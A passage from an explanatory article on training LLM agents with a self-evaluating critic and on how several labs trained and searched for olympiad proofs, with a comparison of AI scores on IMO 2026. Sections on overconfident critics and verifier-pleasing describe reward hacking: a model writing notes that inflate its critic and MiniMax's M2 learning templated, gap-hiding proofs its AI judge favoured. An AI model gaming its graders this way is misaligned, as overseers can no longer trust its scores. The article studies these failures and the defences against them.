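The discovery about red tiles earned no points but gets the highest advantage, because it improved the model's prospects. TEMPO gives the third macro-step a negative advantage without waiting for the final score. If the other attempts also averaged two points, GRPO would give all four macro-steps an advantage of zero, so it would not distinguish the useful discovery from the wasted moves.

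The four advantages add up to zero, which is the final score of 2 minus the initial estimate of 2. The values in between always cancel, so dividing the task changes how the credit is distributed but not the total. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* makes a related point about a smaller unit, one complete output from the model.

That paper, *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), also shows how a score for a long action can be used to update a model that produces one token at a time. The probability of a complete output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give an output probability of 0.36. An update that raises them to 0.55, 0.82 and 0.91 raises the output's probability to about 0.41. The probability of a macro-step, which contains several outputs, is likewise the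 product of their probabilities.

If RedNote switches to the new weights as soon as it updates them during a task, a slightly different model finishes the attempt, and the critic's earlier estimates may no longer apply. It isn't clear from the public descriptions whether attempts continue with the old weights or switch to the new ones.

### Why the critic reasons at length

A conventional critic is usually a network that reads the situation and immediately outputs a number. A critic is useful when rewards are rare, but *DAPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that rare rewards also make it hard to train, because it has few results to learn from.

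RedNote's critic can instead reason in text and use tools before giving its estimate, which is what "test-time-scaled" in the name refers to. In the game above, it might count the remaining moves and work out how many a typical level takes. In a renovation task, it could add up the quotes and compare them with the budget. The model can already do these things, so it doesn't have to learn what a good position looks like entirely from final scores. The extra reasoning takes computing time, but probably much less than finishing a ten-hour task.

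A method can also estimate values without a critic. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) groups attempts that begin identically and later diverge. Suppose four attempts share a beginning and three succeed, so the beginning has a value of 0.75. If two of the four then take the same route and both succeed, that route has a value of 1 and an advantage of +0.25. In the paper's tests, this method beat GRPO on mathematical and medical questions with two small models. (It is also called TEMPO, but is unrelated to RedNote's method.) The values are hard to inflate because they come from real outcomes, but every branch has to finish first, which takes a lot of compute for the tasks RedNote has in mind.

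### What happens if the critic is overconfident

The effect depends on where the critic overestimates. If it adds one point to every estimate in the game, the first three advantages stay the same because the extra point cancels out. The last advantage falls from 0 to −1 because the value after the game ends is fixed at zero, so a reasonable final macro-step looks bad.

Overconfidence about particular situations does more damage. Suppose the model writes a persuasive but wrong explanation of the game in its notes during the third macro-step. The critic reads the notes and estimates the remaining return at 3.5 points instead of 1.

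| Macro-step | Advantage with the accurate critic | Advantage with the overconfident critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Works out that red tiles open doors | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2. Clears a level | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3. Wastes moves on a wrong theory | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| 4. Clears another level, then runs out of moves | 0 | −2.5 |

The advantages still add up to zero, but training now encourages the wasted moves and discourages clearing the last level. If RedNote updates the policy after the third macro-step, the model learns the wrong behavior before the game's result can correct the error. If RedNote ends the attempt at that point, the error is never corrected. Repeated updates could teach the model to write notes that raise the critic's estimates instead of playing well, which is a form of reward hacking.

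According to 字母榜, the actor and critic share all their parameters. This increases the risk because the critic may miss the actor's mistakes, just as a model may miss errors when it checks its own proofs.

In self-evaluation, the critic provides the model's own estimate of its score, and the actual score still comes at the end. 字母榜 compares this to an exam in which students learn after every question whether they got it right, which makes the method sound more reliable than it is.

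Those real marks can keep the critic accurate if enough tasks run to completion. When the game above ends, the trainer can compare the 3.5 further points the critic predicted with the 1 the model earned, and adjust the critic. *TEMPO*, a conference paper on another unrelated method of the same name, supports the need for such checks. It reports that when models train on rewards they generate themselves, the rewards drift as the model changes. Progress soon stalls and the answers become less varied. Its remedy is to recalibrate the critic regularly on questions with known answers.

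RedNote says its training teaches the model to evaluate itself as well as act. Neither van Weelie nor 字母榜 explains what the training compares the critic's estimates with, or how often. This is probably the most important missing detail, because TEMPO's updates are only as good as those estimates.

### The evidence from ARC-AGI-3

RedNote tested TEMPO on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games. According to van Weelie, the model trained with TEMPO had an average score 31.5 per cent higher than the starting checkpoint (the saved version of the model from which training began) and 20.6 per cent higher than a model trained with GRPO. The GRPO comparison is more informative, because almost any further training might improve on the starting checkpoint.

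If both percentages refer to the same average, they also imply the size of GRPO's improvement. On a scale where the starting checkpoint scores 100, TEMPO reached 131.5 and GRPO about 109, so TEMPO's improvement was roughly three and a half times GRPO's.

The differences in percentage points may be small. If TEMPO's score in the comparison were the preview's official 6.9 per cent, GRPO's would be about 5.7 and the starting checkpoint's about 5.2. These figures are only illustrative, because RedNote may have used other games or settings for the chart. A low score leaves open whether TEMPO would help a stronger model as much, though it doesn't mean the training method is poor.

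Van Weelie found the two percentages only in a chart caption, without a table, a measure of variation or the number of times RedNote repeated the training. Reinforcement learning runs can differ considerably by chance, so a single run of each method would be weak evidence for a gap of 20.6 per cent. The published accounts also omit how much computing each method used. TEMPO uses extra computing for its critic, and GRPO might have narrowed the gap if RedNote had given it the same amount for more attempts.

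Test settings can matter more than the training method. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled without retraining when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history once it grew too long. That gain is far larger than the one RedNote reports for TEMPO. RedNote's comparison is fair only if all its models played under the same settings.

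字母榜 reports that the baseline's scores stop improving after many turns, whereas the model trained with TEMPO continues to improve. It attributes this to TEMPO's ability to train the late steps of an attempt. This result fits the method's purpose better than a higher average alone would. The article also describes a video in which the preview reaches stage 33 of *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game it had not trained on, by testing theories and saving them in its notes. The video shows that the model can learn while playing, but it provides little evidence about TEMPO because there is no comparison with a GRPO-trained model playing the same game.

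## How models are trained to write proofs

RedNote has said very little about how it trained dots-note-3.0 to write proofs. The company has disclosed that the contest system ran on a branch of dots3-note preview, reasoned in ordinary language with Python to help, and checked and revised its own drafts. All of that describes the system at work. On training, 机器之心 names the head of RedNote's post-training team, Qiao Chao, but not what the team did. (*Post-training* is everything that follows a model's initial training on a vast amount of text.) RedNote has not disclosed:

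- which problems the branch trained on, or who or what wrote any example solutions
- whether it earned rewards for correct answers, for sound proofs or for neither
- whether a separate verifier marked its attempts, and how often that verifier was wrong
- how many attempts, training steps or processors the training took.

The branch may even have had no special training in proofs. Four other teams published recipes for such training in 2026, which show what it can involve but not what RedNote did. MiniMax trained its general-purpose model M3, and NVIDIA trained two specialised versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra. The other two teams trained much smaller models. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues,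 2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters.

### Learning from example proofs

SU-01 began as a model that was much better at finding answers than at proving them. It scored 69 per cent on IMO-AnswerBench, which checks final answers, but 20 per cent on IMO-ProofBench, which grades complete proofs. Li and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which wrote solutions, criticised them and repaired the faults it found. They trained SU-01 on 338,000 filtered examples, including some from science and programming, and went through the set four times.

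Fine-tuning can damage a model that already works well, because new habits overwrite old ones. The team tried to limit the damage by choosing the order of the examples. They measured each example's *perplexity*, which is high when the model finds the text surprising:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens in the example, and pₜ is the probability the starting model gave to token t. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token had a probability of 0.1. Each pass through the data went from the examples with the highest perplexity to those with the lowest.

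In a trial on a different set of examples, training on the most surprising examples first gave a score of 55.8 per cent on IMO-AnswerBench. Random order gave 39.5, and starting with the least surprising gave 24.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model adapting to unfamiliar reasoning first and then consolidating. Ending each pass on text the model could almost have written itself may also help, by pulling it back towards its old behaviour. Even the best order left the model well below the 69 per cent it started with.

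NVIDIA's fine-tuning was mostly about judging proofs. Of the 414,890 examples Moshkov and colleagues used, 236,360 were verdicts on proofs and 52,016 judged whether such verdicts were reliable. The rest were 58,543 proofs written from scratch and 67,971 revisions. Qu and colleagues used only about 7,500 examples, all of them proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They kept the incorrect proofs because a model might still learn something about proof writing from them.

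Three of the four recipes therefore depend on examples from DeepSeek's models, and a student model can pick up its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. SU-01 scored 0 on Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad after wrongly assuming that it could rearrange columns. The NVIDIA proof that all three versions of the company's model wrongly accepted also relied on an invalid symmetry between columns. It may answer the same problem, since NVIDIA's test set included ten problems from recent competitions. Shared teachers might explain the similar errors, or the mistake might be easy to make on that problem.

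### Rewarding answers, then proofs

Reinforcement learning grades a model's attempts, which provides feedback on whether its own proofs are right that imitating good proofs does not. All four teams compared several attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, so they needed problems on which some attempts would score higher than others. NVIDIA kept problems that its model solved in one, two or three of four attempts. Qu and colleagues dropped problems that their starting model either never solved or solved at least 70 per cent of the time.

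Li and colleagues trained SU-01 with reinforcement learning in two stages. The first used 8,967 problems with checkable answers and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the second, DeepSeekMath-V2 graded the whole argument and gave a reward of 1 only if the proof was valid and complete, so this stage could also use 16,287 problems without a checkable answer. Together, the stages took 200 training steps. Each step had 128 tasks with eight attempts per task, for a total of about 205,000 attempts.

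The team tested the model after each stage:

| Stage | IMO-AnswerBench (%) | IMO-ProofBench, basic half (%) | IMO-ProofBench, advanced half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After imitating examples | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After rewards for answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After rewards for proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

Rewarding correct answers raised the proof scores by 19 and 10 points, although nobody marked proofs in that stage. Most of the ability to write basic proofs came from imitation and from practice at getting answers right. Rewarding proofs then made almost no difference on the basic half but added 13 points on the advanced half. If RedNote's branch followed a similar path, general training in reasoning could account for much of its ability to write proofs, but special training would have helped most on the hardest Olympiad problems.

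To help the model learn more from difficult problems, the team also reused failed proofs in the second stage. When more than half of the attempts at a problem failed, the team gave the model the failed proofs and had it find the errors and write a corrected solution. These correction tasks made up about a fifth of each batch.

The other method, *experience replay*, reuses rare successes. If exactly one of eight attempts at a problem succeeded, the team stored that proof and brought it back in later batches. If the next eight attempts all failed, the stored proof gave the group a success to compare them with. The team retired a problem once at least four new attempts in a group succeeded.

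Replay would be riskier if the model were rewarded only for correct answers, since the one success might be a lucky guess. A verifier that reads the whole proof makes this less likely. Li and colleagues don't appear to have tested the model without replay or without the repair tasks, so it isn't clear how much either contributed to the 13 points.

### Rewards for partial progress

DeepSeekMath-V2 gave SU-01 no credit for a nearly complete proof. Qu and colleagues instead used a *rubric*, a marking scheme like the one Olympiad coordinators follow. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a rubric for each of about 5,000 problems, listing the steps that earn points, the mistakes that earn nothing and the gaps that limit the total. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, used the rubric to mark each attempt from 0 to 7.

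One of their rubrics gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0, 1 and 5, an average of 1.5. The attempt that proved boundedness is 3.5 points above average, so training makes that kind of argument more likely. With all-or-nothing marking, all four would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

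The resulting 4-billion-parameter model, QED-Nano, scored 40 per cent on IMO-ProofBench without a harness. SU-01 scored 57.6 per cent, averaged across the benchmark's two halves, but QED-Nano's score was twice that of the much larger model SU-01 was trained from.

A rubric based on one known solution may undervalue a different one. If the rubric for the stick-cutting problem were based on the usual argument about graphs, a marker following it too literally might give RedNote's induction few points. Human coordinators can extend a rubric to cover an unexpected proof, but a training run may mark thousands of attempts an hour without human review.

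### How a model learns to please its verifier

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. All eight proofs are wrong, but the verifier gives 7 points to a persuasive one and 0 to the rest. That proof scores more than 6 points above the group's average of 0.875, so training makes the model more likely to write that way, and the group has no correct proof to counter this effect. A verifier's mistakes therefore do the most harm on the hardest problems, which are the ones the team most wants the model to learn from.

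MiniMax describes this happening to M2, an earlier series of its models. A single AI judge with a rubric marked the proofs, and for several hundred rounds of training the scores looked healthy. When the team examined the proofs, it found four problems:

- The visible proofs had grown from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, which made weak steps harder to find.
- More than 80 per cent followed the same template, with numbered steps and a section headed "Verification", whether or not it suited the problem.
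- Phrases such as "it can be shown" appeared exactly where the difficult part of the argument should have been.
- The model had learned which phrasings this particular judge liked and which errors it tended to forgive.

MiniMax had another judge mark 30 proofs with perfect scores from late in the run. The judge rated 5 correct, 15 partially correct and 10 incorrect. The paper calls it an "expert judge" but also says that it was "prompted", so it was probably another AI model.

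One of the proofs concerned floor tiles whose shape appeared in a figure that was missing from the training data. The model tried several shapes. It expected the two floors in the question to have different answers, found that two-by-two squares would give that result, and solved the problem for squares. The original verifier gave the proof full marks, but the new judge gave it 0.1 out of 1.

Another example shows that the new judge was unreliable too. Problem 5 of the 2010 Olympiad starts with six boxes in a row, each holding one coin. One move takes a coin from a box and puts two in the next box. The other takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. The question is whether these moves can empty the first five boxes and leave exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last. The model answered yes but asserted the main step without proving it, so the judge was right to give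 it a low mark.

But the judge also gave the correct answer as no, when it is yes. Its argument gave the boxes weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and relied on the false claim that neither move changes the remainder when the weighted total is divided by 2011. Taking a coin from the first box and putting two in the second changes the total by −1 + 2 + 2 = 3. MiniMax's paper repeats the judge's mistake. The figures of 5, 15 and 10 are therefore rough, but a gap this large between two judges still suggests that something had gone badly wrong in training.

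### Defences against false positives

For M3, MiniMax built a verifier designed mainly to avoid accepting flawed proofs. Each proof goes through four steps:

1. Simple rules give zero to empty answers, endless repetition and proofs that exceed the length limit.
2. Another model removes stock openings, step headings and "verification" sections, so that the judges see little besides the mathematics.
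3. Three AI judges mark the proof separately. Two use a rubric and one looks for errors without one.
4. The lowest of the three marks becomes the reward.

If the judges give 7, 7 and 2, the reward is 2. The average, 5.3, would have been high enough to encourage a proof that one judge thought seriously flawed. MiniMax also ignores a group of attempts if their scores are almost equal, because small differences are more likely to come from the judges than from the proofs.

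Using the lowest mark as the reward is safe but discourages unusual proofs, because a single judge who misses the point can veto the other two. It may also affect style. Expert reviewers found M3's solutions to the three more routine problems of the 2025 Olympiad correct but long-winded, with exhaustive lists of cases where a shorter argument would have shown why the result was true. MiniMax attributes this to the strict reward. Readers described RedNote's proof of Problem 3 as compact and natural, but one proof is weak evidence of how the model was rewarded.

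The other teams' defences were simpler. Li and colleagues checked each output for broken formatting, stray control markers and heavy repetition before passing it to the verifier, and replaced any that failed with a harmless fallback answer. These checks stop outputs that exploit the verifier's input format, but they don't catch fluent false arguments. Qu and colleagues listed claims that earn no marks in their rubrics. They also removed problems with images, which would have excluded the problem about tiles.

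NVIDIA used GPT-5.5 to grade the model's proofs of 133 other problems during training. GPT-5.5 played no part in the rewards, so its grades are a useful check on them. If the reward rises while the grades stay flat, the model is probably learning to exploit flaws in the verifier. Both rose in NVIDIA's run, though GPT-5.5 may miss some of the same errors as the verifier.

### Training models to find and repair errors

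M3's three judges were slow and expensive, so MiniMax trained a version of M3 to mark proofs in their place. This version, the Verifier Expert, learned from proofs that the judges had marked and the criticism from whichever judge gave the lowest mark. It has to analyse a proof, list each error and then choose one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong".

MiniMax could have trained it to predict a mark from 0 to 7. But a model can often guess a mark from the look of a proof without finding the mistake. The reward therefore depends mostly on the errors:

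reward = 0.7 × match with the judge's errors + 0.3 × match with the judge's verdict

A verifier that finds the right error but gives a verdict one step too harsh scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. One that guesses the right verdict but lists the wrong errors scores 0.3. "Right" here means agreeing with the earlier judges, so the model can learn their mistakes.

The 300 proofs on which Moshkov and colleagues tested their verifiers also show what training did to each version of the model. Here a proof counts as accepted only if all eight of a version's readings were favourable:

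| Version of NVIDIA's model | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 77% | 32% | 63% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36% | 12% | 67% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 5% | 83% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of correct and flawed proofs in the set. Both kinds of training made the model much stricter, but reinforcement learning hardly made its acceptances more trustworthy. Supervised fine-tuning did make them more trustworthy, unsurprisingly, since more than half of its examples were verdicts on proofs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-RL*, the page for the version trained by reinforcement learning, also describes that version as trained to identify mistakes, but the paper says the problems for that stage were for training the model to generate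 proofs.

Models need separate training to repair proofs, because they have to fix the faulty step without breaking the rest. MiniMax gave its proof-writing model flawed proofs, each with a list of errors, and had it attempt several corrections of each. The team then fine-tuned the model only on corrections in which the strict verifier found no errors. This avoids rewarding plausible rewording, to the extent that the verifier can detect it.

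MiniMax then merged the three abilities into one set of weights, the released M3. The instructions in each call determine whether the model writes, verifies or repairs a proof. One model is cheaper to run than three, but the writer and the verifier share blind spots.

### Searching with the trained model

MaxProof is MiniMax's harness for M3. It works somewhat like breeding, with a population of proofs from which the best produce the next generation:

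1. M3 writes 32 proofs and marks each of them four times. The lowest mark counts.
2. The harness picks four of the best proofs, avoiding near-copies and any that already have full marks.
3. For each of the four, M3 writes a *patch*, which fixes the listed errors, and a *rewrite*, which tries a different route. Both can use short summaries of the other attempts.
4. The new proofs join the population. This repeats for up to ten rounds, but the search stops early once two proofs have full marks, since one alone might be a false positive.
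5. The top four proofs enter a knockout tournament. M3 compares them in pairs, with three votes per match, and MaxProof submits the winner.

The search produces at most 32 + 10 × 8 = 112 proofs per problem. NVIDIA's settings allowed up to 1,728.

With MaxProof, M3 scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 Olympiad and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format. MiniMax ran these tests itself after the contests. It had removed both sets of problems from its proof-training data, and its expert reviewers agreed that all nine solutions that received full marks were correct.

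MiniMax doesn't appear to have tested the system with individual parts removed, such as the repair training or one layer of the verifier. The only direct comparison is between a single attempt and the whole search. But the paper gives the best score in the population after every round, and adding these up across the six problems gives a rough idea of what each part of the search contributed:

| | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
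|---|---|---|
| Single attempt by M3 | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 proofs | 24 | 36 |
| Best proofs after all rounds | 35 | 40 |
| Proofs that MaxProof submitted | 35 | 36 |

On the 2025 Olympiad, patches and rewrites added 11 points. For Problem 1, the best of the first 32 proofs earned 1 point, and a complete proof appeared only in the fourth round. On the USAMO, revision didn't raise the score. The first 32 proofs already included ones worth 36 points in total. A rewrite in the eighth round raised the best proof of Problem 2 from 2 points to 6, but M3 selected a 2-point proof in the tournament because of its style.

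In the table, the best of 32 proofs on the 2025 Olympiad scores lower than a single attempt, which should not happen, so the two rows probably reflect different marking. According to a note in the paper, USAMO Problem 6 reached full marks only in the fourth round, but the round-by-round scores show full marks from the start. The exact differences are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which is that revision helped on one contest and its benefit was lost in selection on the other.

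Extra drafts and revision did not help M3 with Problem 6 of the 2025 Olympiad, where its best score was 0 in every round. MiniMax concludes that M3 had no workable idea for the search to improve.

SU-01 uses a simpler loop, in which the model drafts a solution, revises it, reports the remaining errors and revises again until the proof repeatedly passes its checks. The loop raised its score from 57.6 to 70.2 per cent on IMO-ProofBench, from 21 to 35 on the 2025 Olympiad and from 15 to 35 on the 2026 USAMO. Human experts marked the olympiad solutions from the loop, but an automatic system marked the single attempts made without it, so part of the olympiad gains could come from the marking. On the USAMO, a typical first draft took 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check 29,000.

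Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano with part of its harness in place. The model reasons for a while, then continues from a summary of its progress. This let them train on fairly short pieces of text while preparing the model to work for much longer. With up to 2 million tokens per problem, QED-Nano's score on IMO-ProofBench rose from 40 to 57 per cent.

A good search can also make up for weaker training. NVIDIA ran each version of its model alone on 30 test problems, worth 210 points. After one round, the accepted proofs were worth 34 points for the general release, 47 for the version trained by reinforcement learning and 70 for the fine-tuned one. After eight rounds, the totals were 145, 152 and 147. When the team also counted the best proof for each problem where none was accepted, the reinforcement learning version led more clearly, with 180 points to the general release's 162. All three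 versions together reached 188 but used more computing.

### What the hardware requirements look like

Anyone can download NVIDIA's model versions, training data and code, but few have the hardware to repeat the work. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters of one version alone take up 1.1 terabytes of memory, and the contest system used three versions. Fine-tuning ran on 512 of NVIDIA's GB200 processors, and reinforcement learning on 1,088. The contest run used about 4,800 processor-hours over two sessions of four and a half hours, an average of around 530 processors.

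SU-01 and QED-Nano show that a team can train a capable proof-writer at a much smaller scale. Qu and colleagues used 11 machines for their main reinforcement learning runs, seven to generate proofs and four to update the model. The dots3-note preview is between these models and Nemotron in size, with about half of Nemotron's total parameters and less than a third of its active ones. RedNote could therefore have run a search like NVIDIA's with considerably less compute per token.

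### Which stages match RedNote's description

The four recipes differ in detail but share most of these stages. The last column compares them with what RedNote has disclosed about the contest system.

| Stage | MiniMax M3 | SU-01 | QED-Nano | NVIDIA | RedNote's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate example solutions | for repairs | yes | yes | yes, one version | not disclosed |
| Choose problems of suitable difficulty | yes | yes | yes | yes | not disclosed |
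| Earn rewards for whole proofs | lowest of three marks, 0 to 7 | 0 or 1 | rubric, 0 to 7 | yes, one version | not disclosed |
| Train the model to find errors | separate expert, later merged | from examples | grader is a separate, existing model | from examples | not disclosed |
| Train the model to revise its work | separate expert, later merged | from examples and failed attempts | from summaries of its progress | from examples | not disclosed |
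| Revise the work repeatedly during the test | yes | yes | yes | yes | **matches** |

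## How other systems did on the same problems

Within about ten days of the second exam, companies and outside testers had credited at least five other AI systems with 42 points on the 2026 problems. Several were already on sale. But most of the scores came from private marking, and test conditions varied a lot.

### Huawei's Celia

Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company, announced on 22 July that Celia, the assistant on its devices, had achieved a perfect score. RedNote's perfect score was reported the same day. AFP quotes Huawei as saying Celia, whose Chinese name is Xiaoyi, had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" across several mathematical fields.

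Little else about the system seems to be public. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a short digest of the announcement, describes an agent built on Huawei's open model openPangu 2.0 Pro and mentions "tool collaboration" without naming the tools. The model is a mixture of experts with 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active for each token. It has nearly twice as many total parameters as the dots3-note preview, but only an eighth more active parameters. Huawei optimised it for its own Ascend processors, so the result also serves as advertising for an alternative to NVIDIA's hardware for this kind of work.

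It is unclear who marked Celia's proofs. 网易 called RedNote's system the first Chinese model with official certification, which is slight evidence that IMO graders did not mark Celia's proofs. But 网易 published its report on the day of both announcements and could easily have missed an official certification for Celia. Until somebody names the graders, Celia's score of 42 is best treated as Huawei's own figure.

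### Who else entered officially

NVIDIA's system scored 30 points, the only other 2026 score that IMO graders are known to have given an AI system. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have announced an official entry in 2026, though they dominated the news in 2025.

RedNote did not say what time limit its system had. In NVIDIA's account, Moshkov and colleagues refer to a competition deadline of four and a half hours for each day's problems, the same as the students had. If the organisers gave every company the same limit, it applied to RedNote's system too.

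More time would not have closed much of the gap between the two systems. All four of NVIDIA's full-mark proofs were ready within 76 minutes of the start of a session, and the other two submissions within 100. The search continued until the deadline but found nothing better. The team let it run on afterwards, and after nearly eight and a half hours it produced a stronger attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians marked at 4 out of 7 without seeing the official marking scheme. That mark would have raised the total to 33, with no improvement on Problem 3.

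### Perfect scores from models on sale

The investor Deedy Das reported on LinkedIn that Kimi K3 and one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Axiom Math got perfect scores in his tests. AFP, which reported on the post, doesn't say how he prompted the models, how many attempts he allowed, who marked the proofs or what the runs cost. These scores would be fairly weak evidence on their own, but other tests point the same way.

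The best-documented perfect score is the one Anthropic reported for its own model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated eight days after the second exam, describes a test with no harness and no tools. The model had to write each proof in a single response of at most 256,000 tokens, including its reasoning. It solved every problem four times, and a panel of three AI models unanimously judged all 24 proofs correct. Human experts then marked one proof per problem, which Anthropic had picked in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

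Anthropic chose the judges, and two of the three were its own models. It also allowed a retry when an attempt ran out of tokens, which one of the 24 solutions needed. But solving each problem four times makes this result more informative than a single score of 42. A model that solved Problem 3 only half the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting it right four times in a row. With a limit of 256,000 tokens per problem, six proofs took at most about 1.5 million tokens, not counting any abandoned attempts. NVIDIA's system generated 1,500 times as many and scored 12 points less.

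The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers two other models on sale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AutoFyn is a harness, and its developers tested five models on the problems, both in AutoFyn and in each company's own coding program. They gave 7 points only for a complete argument and 0 if any essential step lacked a proof. A different AI model audited each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem in both setups. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2 points from AutoFyn, so it can't have averaged more than 40 out of 42 in OpenAI's own program. Cline reports that other groups have recorded a 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can get full marks but doesn't always.

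AutoFyn helped a weaker model, GLM 5.2, far more, raising its score from 20.7 points to 32.0, from bronze to gold, without changing its weights. But the weaker models did not solve Problem 3 in any of their 18 runs across the two set-ups. This suggests that RedNote's harness could have contributed a large part of its score, though it probably doesn't fully explain the solution to Problem 3. The underlying model must have been able to find that proof at least occasionally.

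### Proofs that Lean checked

AI graders can be fooled, and formal proofs avoid most of that risk. Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, translates a problem from ordinary language into the formal language Lean and proves it there, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) did the same with two general-purpose models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Its harness, which works over many sessions and keeps a shared wiki of notes, solved all six problems in Lean with each model, under grading that gave no partial credit. The Kimi K3 result is the best support for Das's score of 42 for that model, although the harness is different and the models started from formal versions of the problems that Axiom Math had written.

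Lean guarantees that a proof matches the formal statement, but the formal statement may not match the problem. If the Lean version of Problem 3 stated only that Liu can secure his share, Lean would accept a correct proof of that, even though half the solution would be missing. *Magenta* (2026) describes another system tested on the 2026 problems. To catch such gaps, the system ends with an AI judge that compares the Lean statement and proof with the original problem and the informal argument, and marks the solution incomplete if the Lean version leaves something out. The system therefore still relies on an AI model's judgement, though for a much easier task than checking a whole proof.

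### Gold for 12 cents

The cheapest gold-level result comes from Cline's test of eight models in its own coding tool, where DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, scored 30 points for 12 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much. Each model received a problem, an instruction to submit its strongest complete solution, and a single tool for submitting it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements.

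Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score *on each problem*. To see how much this can matter, consider three invented attempts by one model:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Attempt B | 7 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Attempt C | 7 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 24 |
| Best on each problem | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |

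The attempts average 23.3 points, and none scores above silver. The bottom row is a gold, identical to the row Cline published for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The real attempts may have been better than these, but the published scores don't show whether they were.

A student submits one answer to each problem, so the fair comparison is with a single attempt or with a system that has to choose its own best proof before marking. RedNote's system had to choose before marking, whereas Cline chose after seeing the marks, which amounts to giving the model a perfect verifier.

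The method inflates a score only if the attempts differ, so a model that reliably solves three problems and always scores zero on the others gains nothing from extra attempts. GLM 5.2 got 7, 0, 0, 7, 7 and 0 in Cline's test, for 21 points, almost the same as its 20.7 in the AutoFyn comparison without the harness.

The marking of partial solutions is another weak point. DeepSeek V4 Flash completely solved only Problems 1, 4 and 5, so 9 of its 30 points came from incomplete proofs, including 3 on Problem 3 and 2 on Problem 6. On those two problems, AI judges gave NVIDIA's proofs about two points more in total than the official graders did. If DeepSeek V4 Flash's score were also two points too high, its correct total would be 28, just short of gold.

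The 12-cent price also needs correcting, because it covers only the model's best run, while the 30 points may combine several runs. But even ten runs at that price would cost only $1.20. The finding that a cheap open model gets close to a gold medal seems to hold whether its score is above or below the gold cutoff.

### The results together

A dash in the table stands for a detail that the reports on a test leave out.

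| System | Score | Who marked it | Tools | Time | Cost | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO graders | Python | – | – | no, only a related model |
| Celia | 42 | – | some, not named | – | – | underlying model only |
| NVIDIA's system | 30 | IMO graders | none | 9 hours | 4,800 processor-hours | yes |
| Claude Opus 5, tested by Anthropic | 42 | AI models, plus human experts for six proofs | none | – | – | yes |
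| Kimi K3, tested by Das | 42 | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Axiom Math, tested by Das | 42 each | – | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by Cline | 42, best attempts | AI models | none | – | $3.23 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5, tested by Cline | 41, best attempts | AI models | none | – | $17.20 | yes |
| Kimi K3, tested by Cline | 35, best attempts | AI models | none | – | $5.13 | yes |
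| DeepSeek V4 Flash, tested by Cline | 30, best attempts | AI models | none | – | $0.12 | yes |
| GLM 5.2 in AutoFyn | 32 | AI models, with medallists reviewing | – | – | – | model, yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol or Kimi K3 in the Humanize harness | all six solved | Lean | Lean | – | – | models, yes |

The same model can score quite differently from one test to the next. Kimi K3 scored 42 for Das and 35 for Cline, even though Cline kept the model's best attempts. Their budgets, set-ups and markers may all have differed. A score on these problems therefore reflects the harness, budget and markers as well as the model. Other people can repeat the test on a model that is on sale, but nobody outside RedNote can repeat it on dots-note-3.0.

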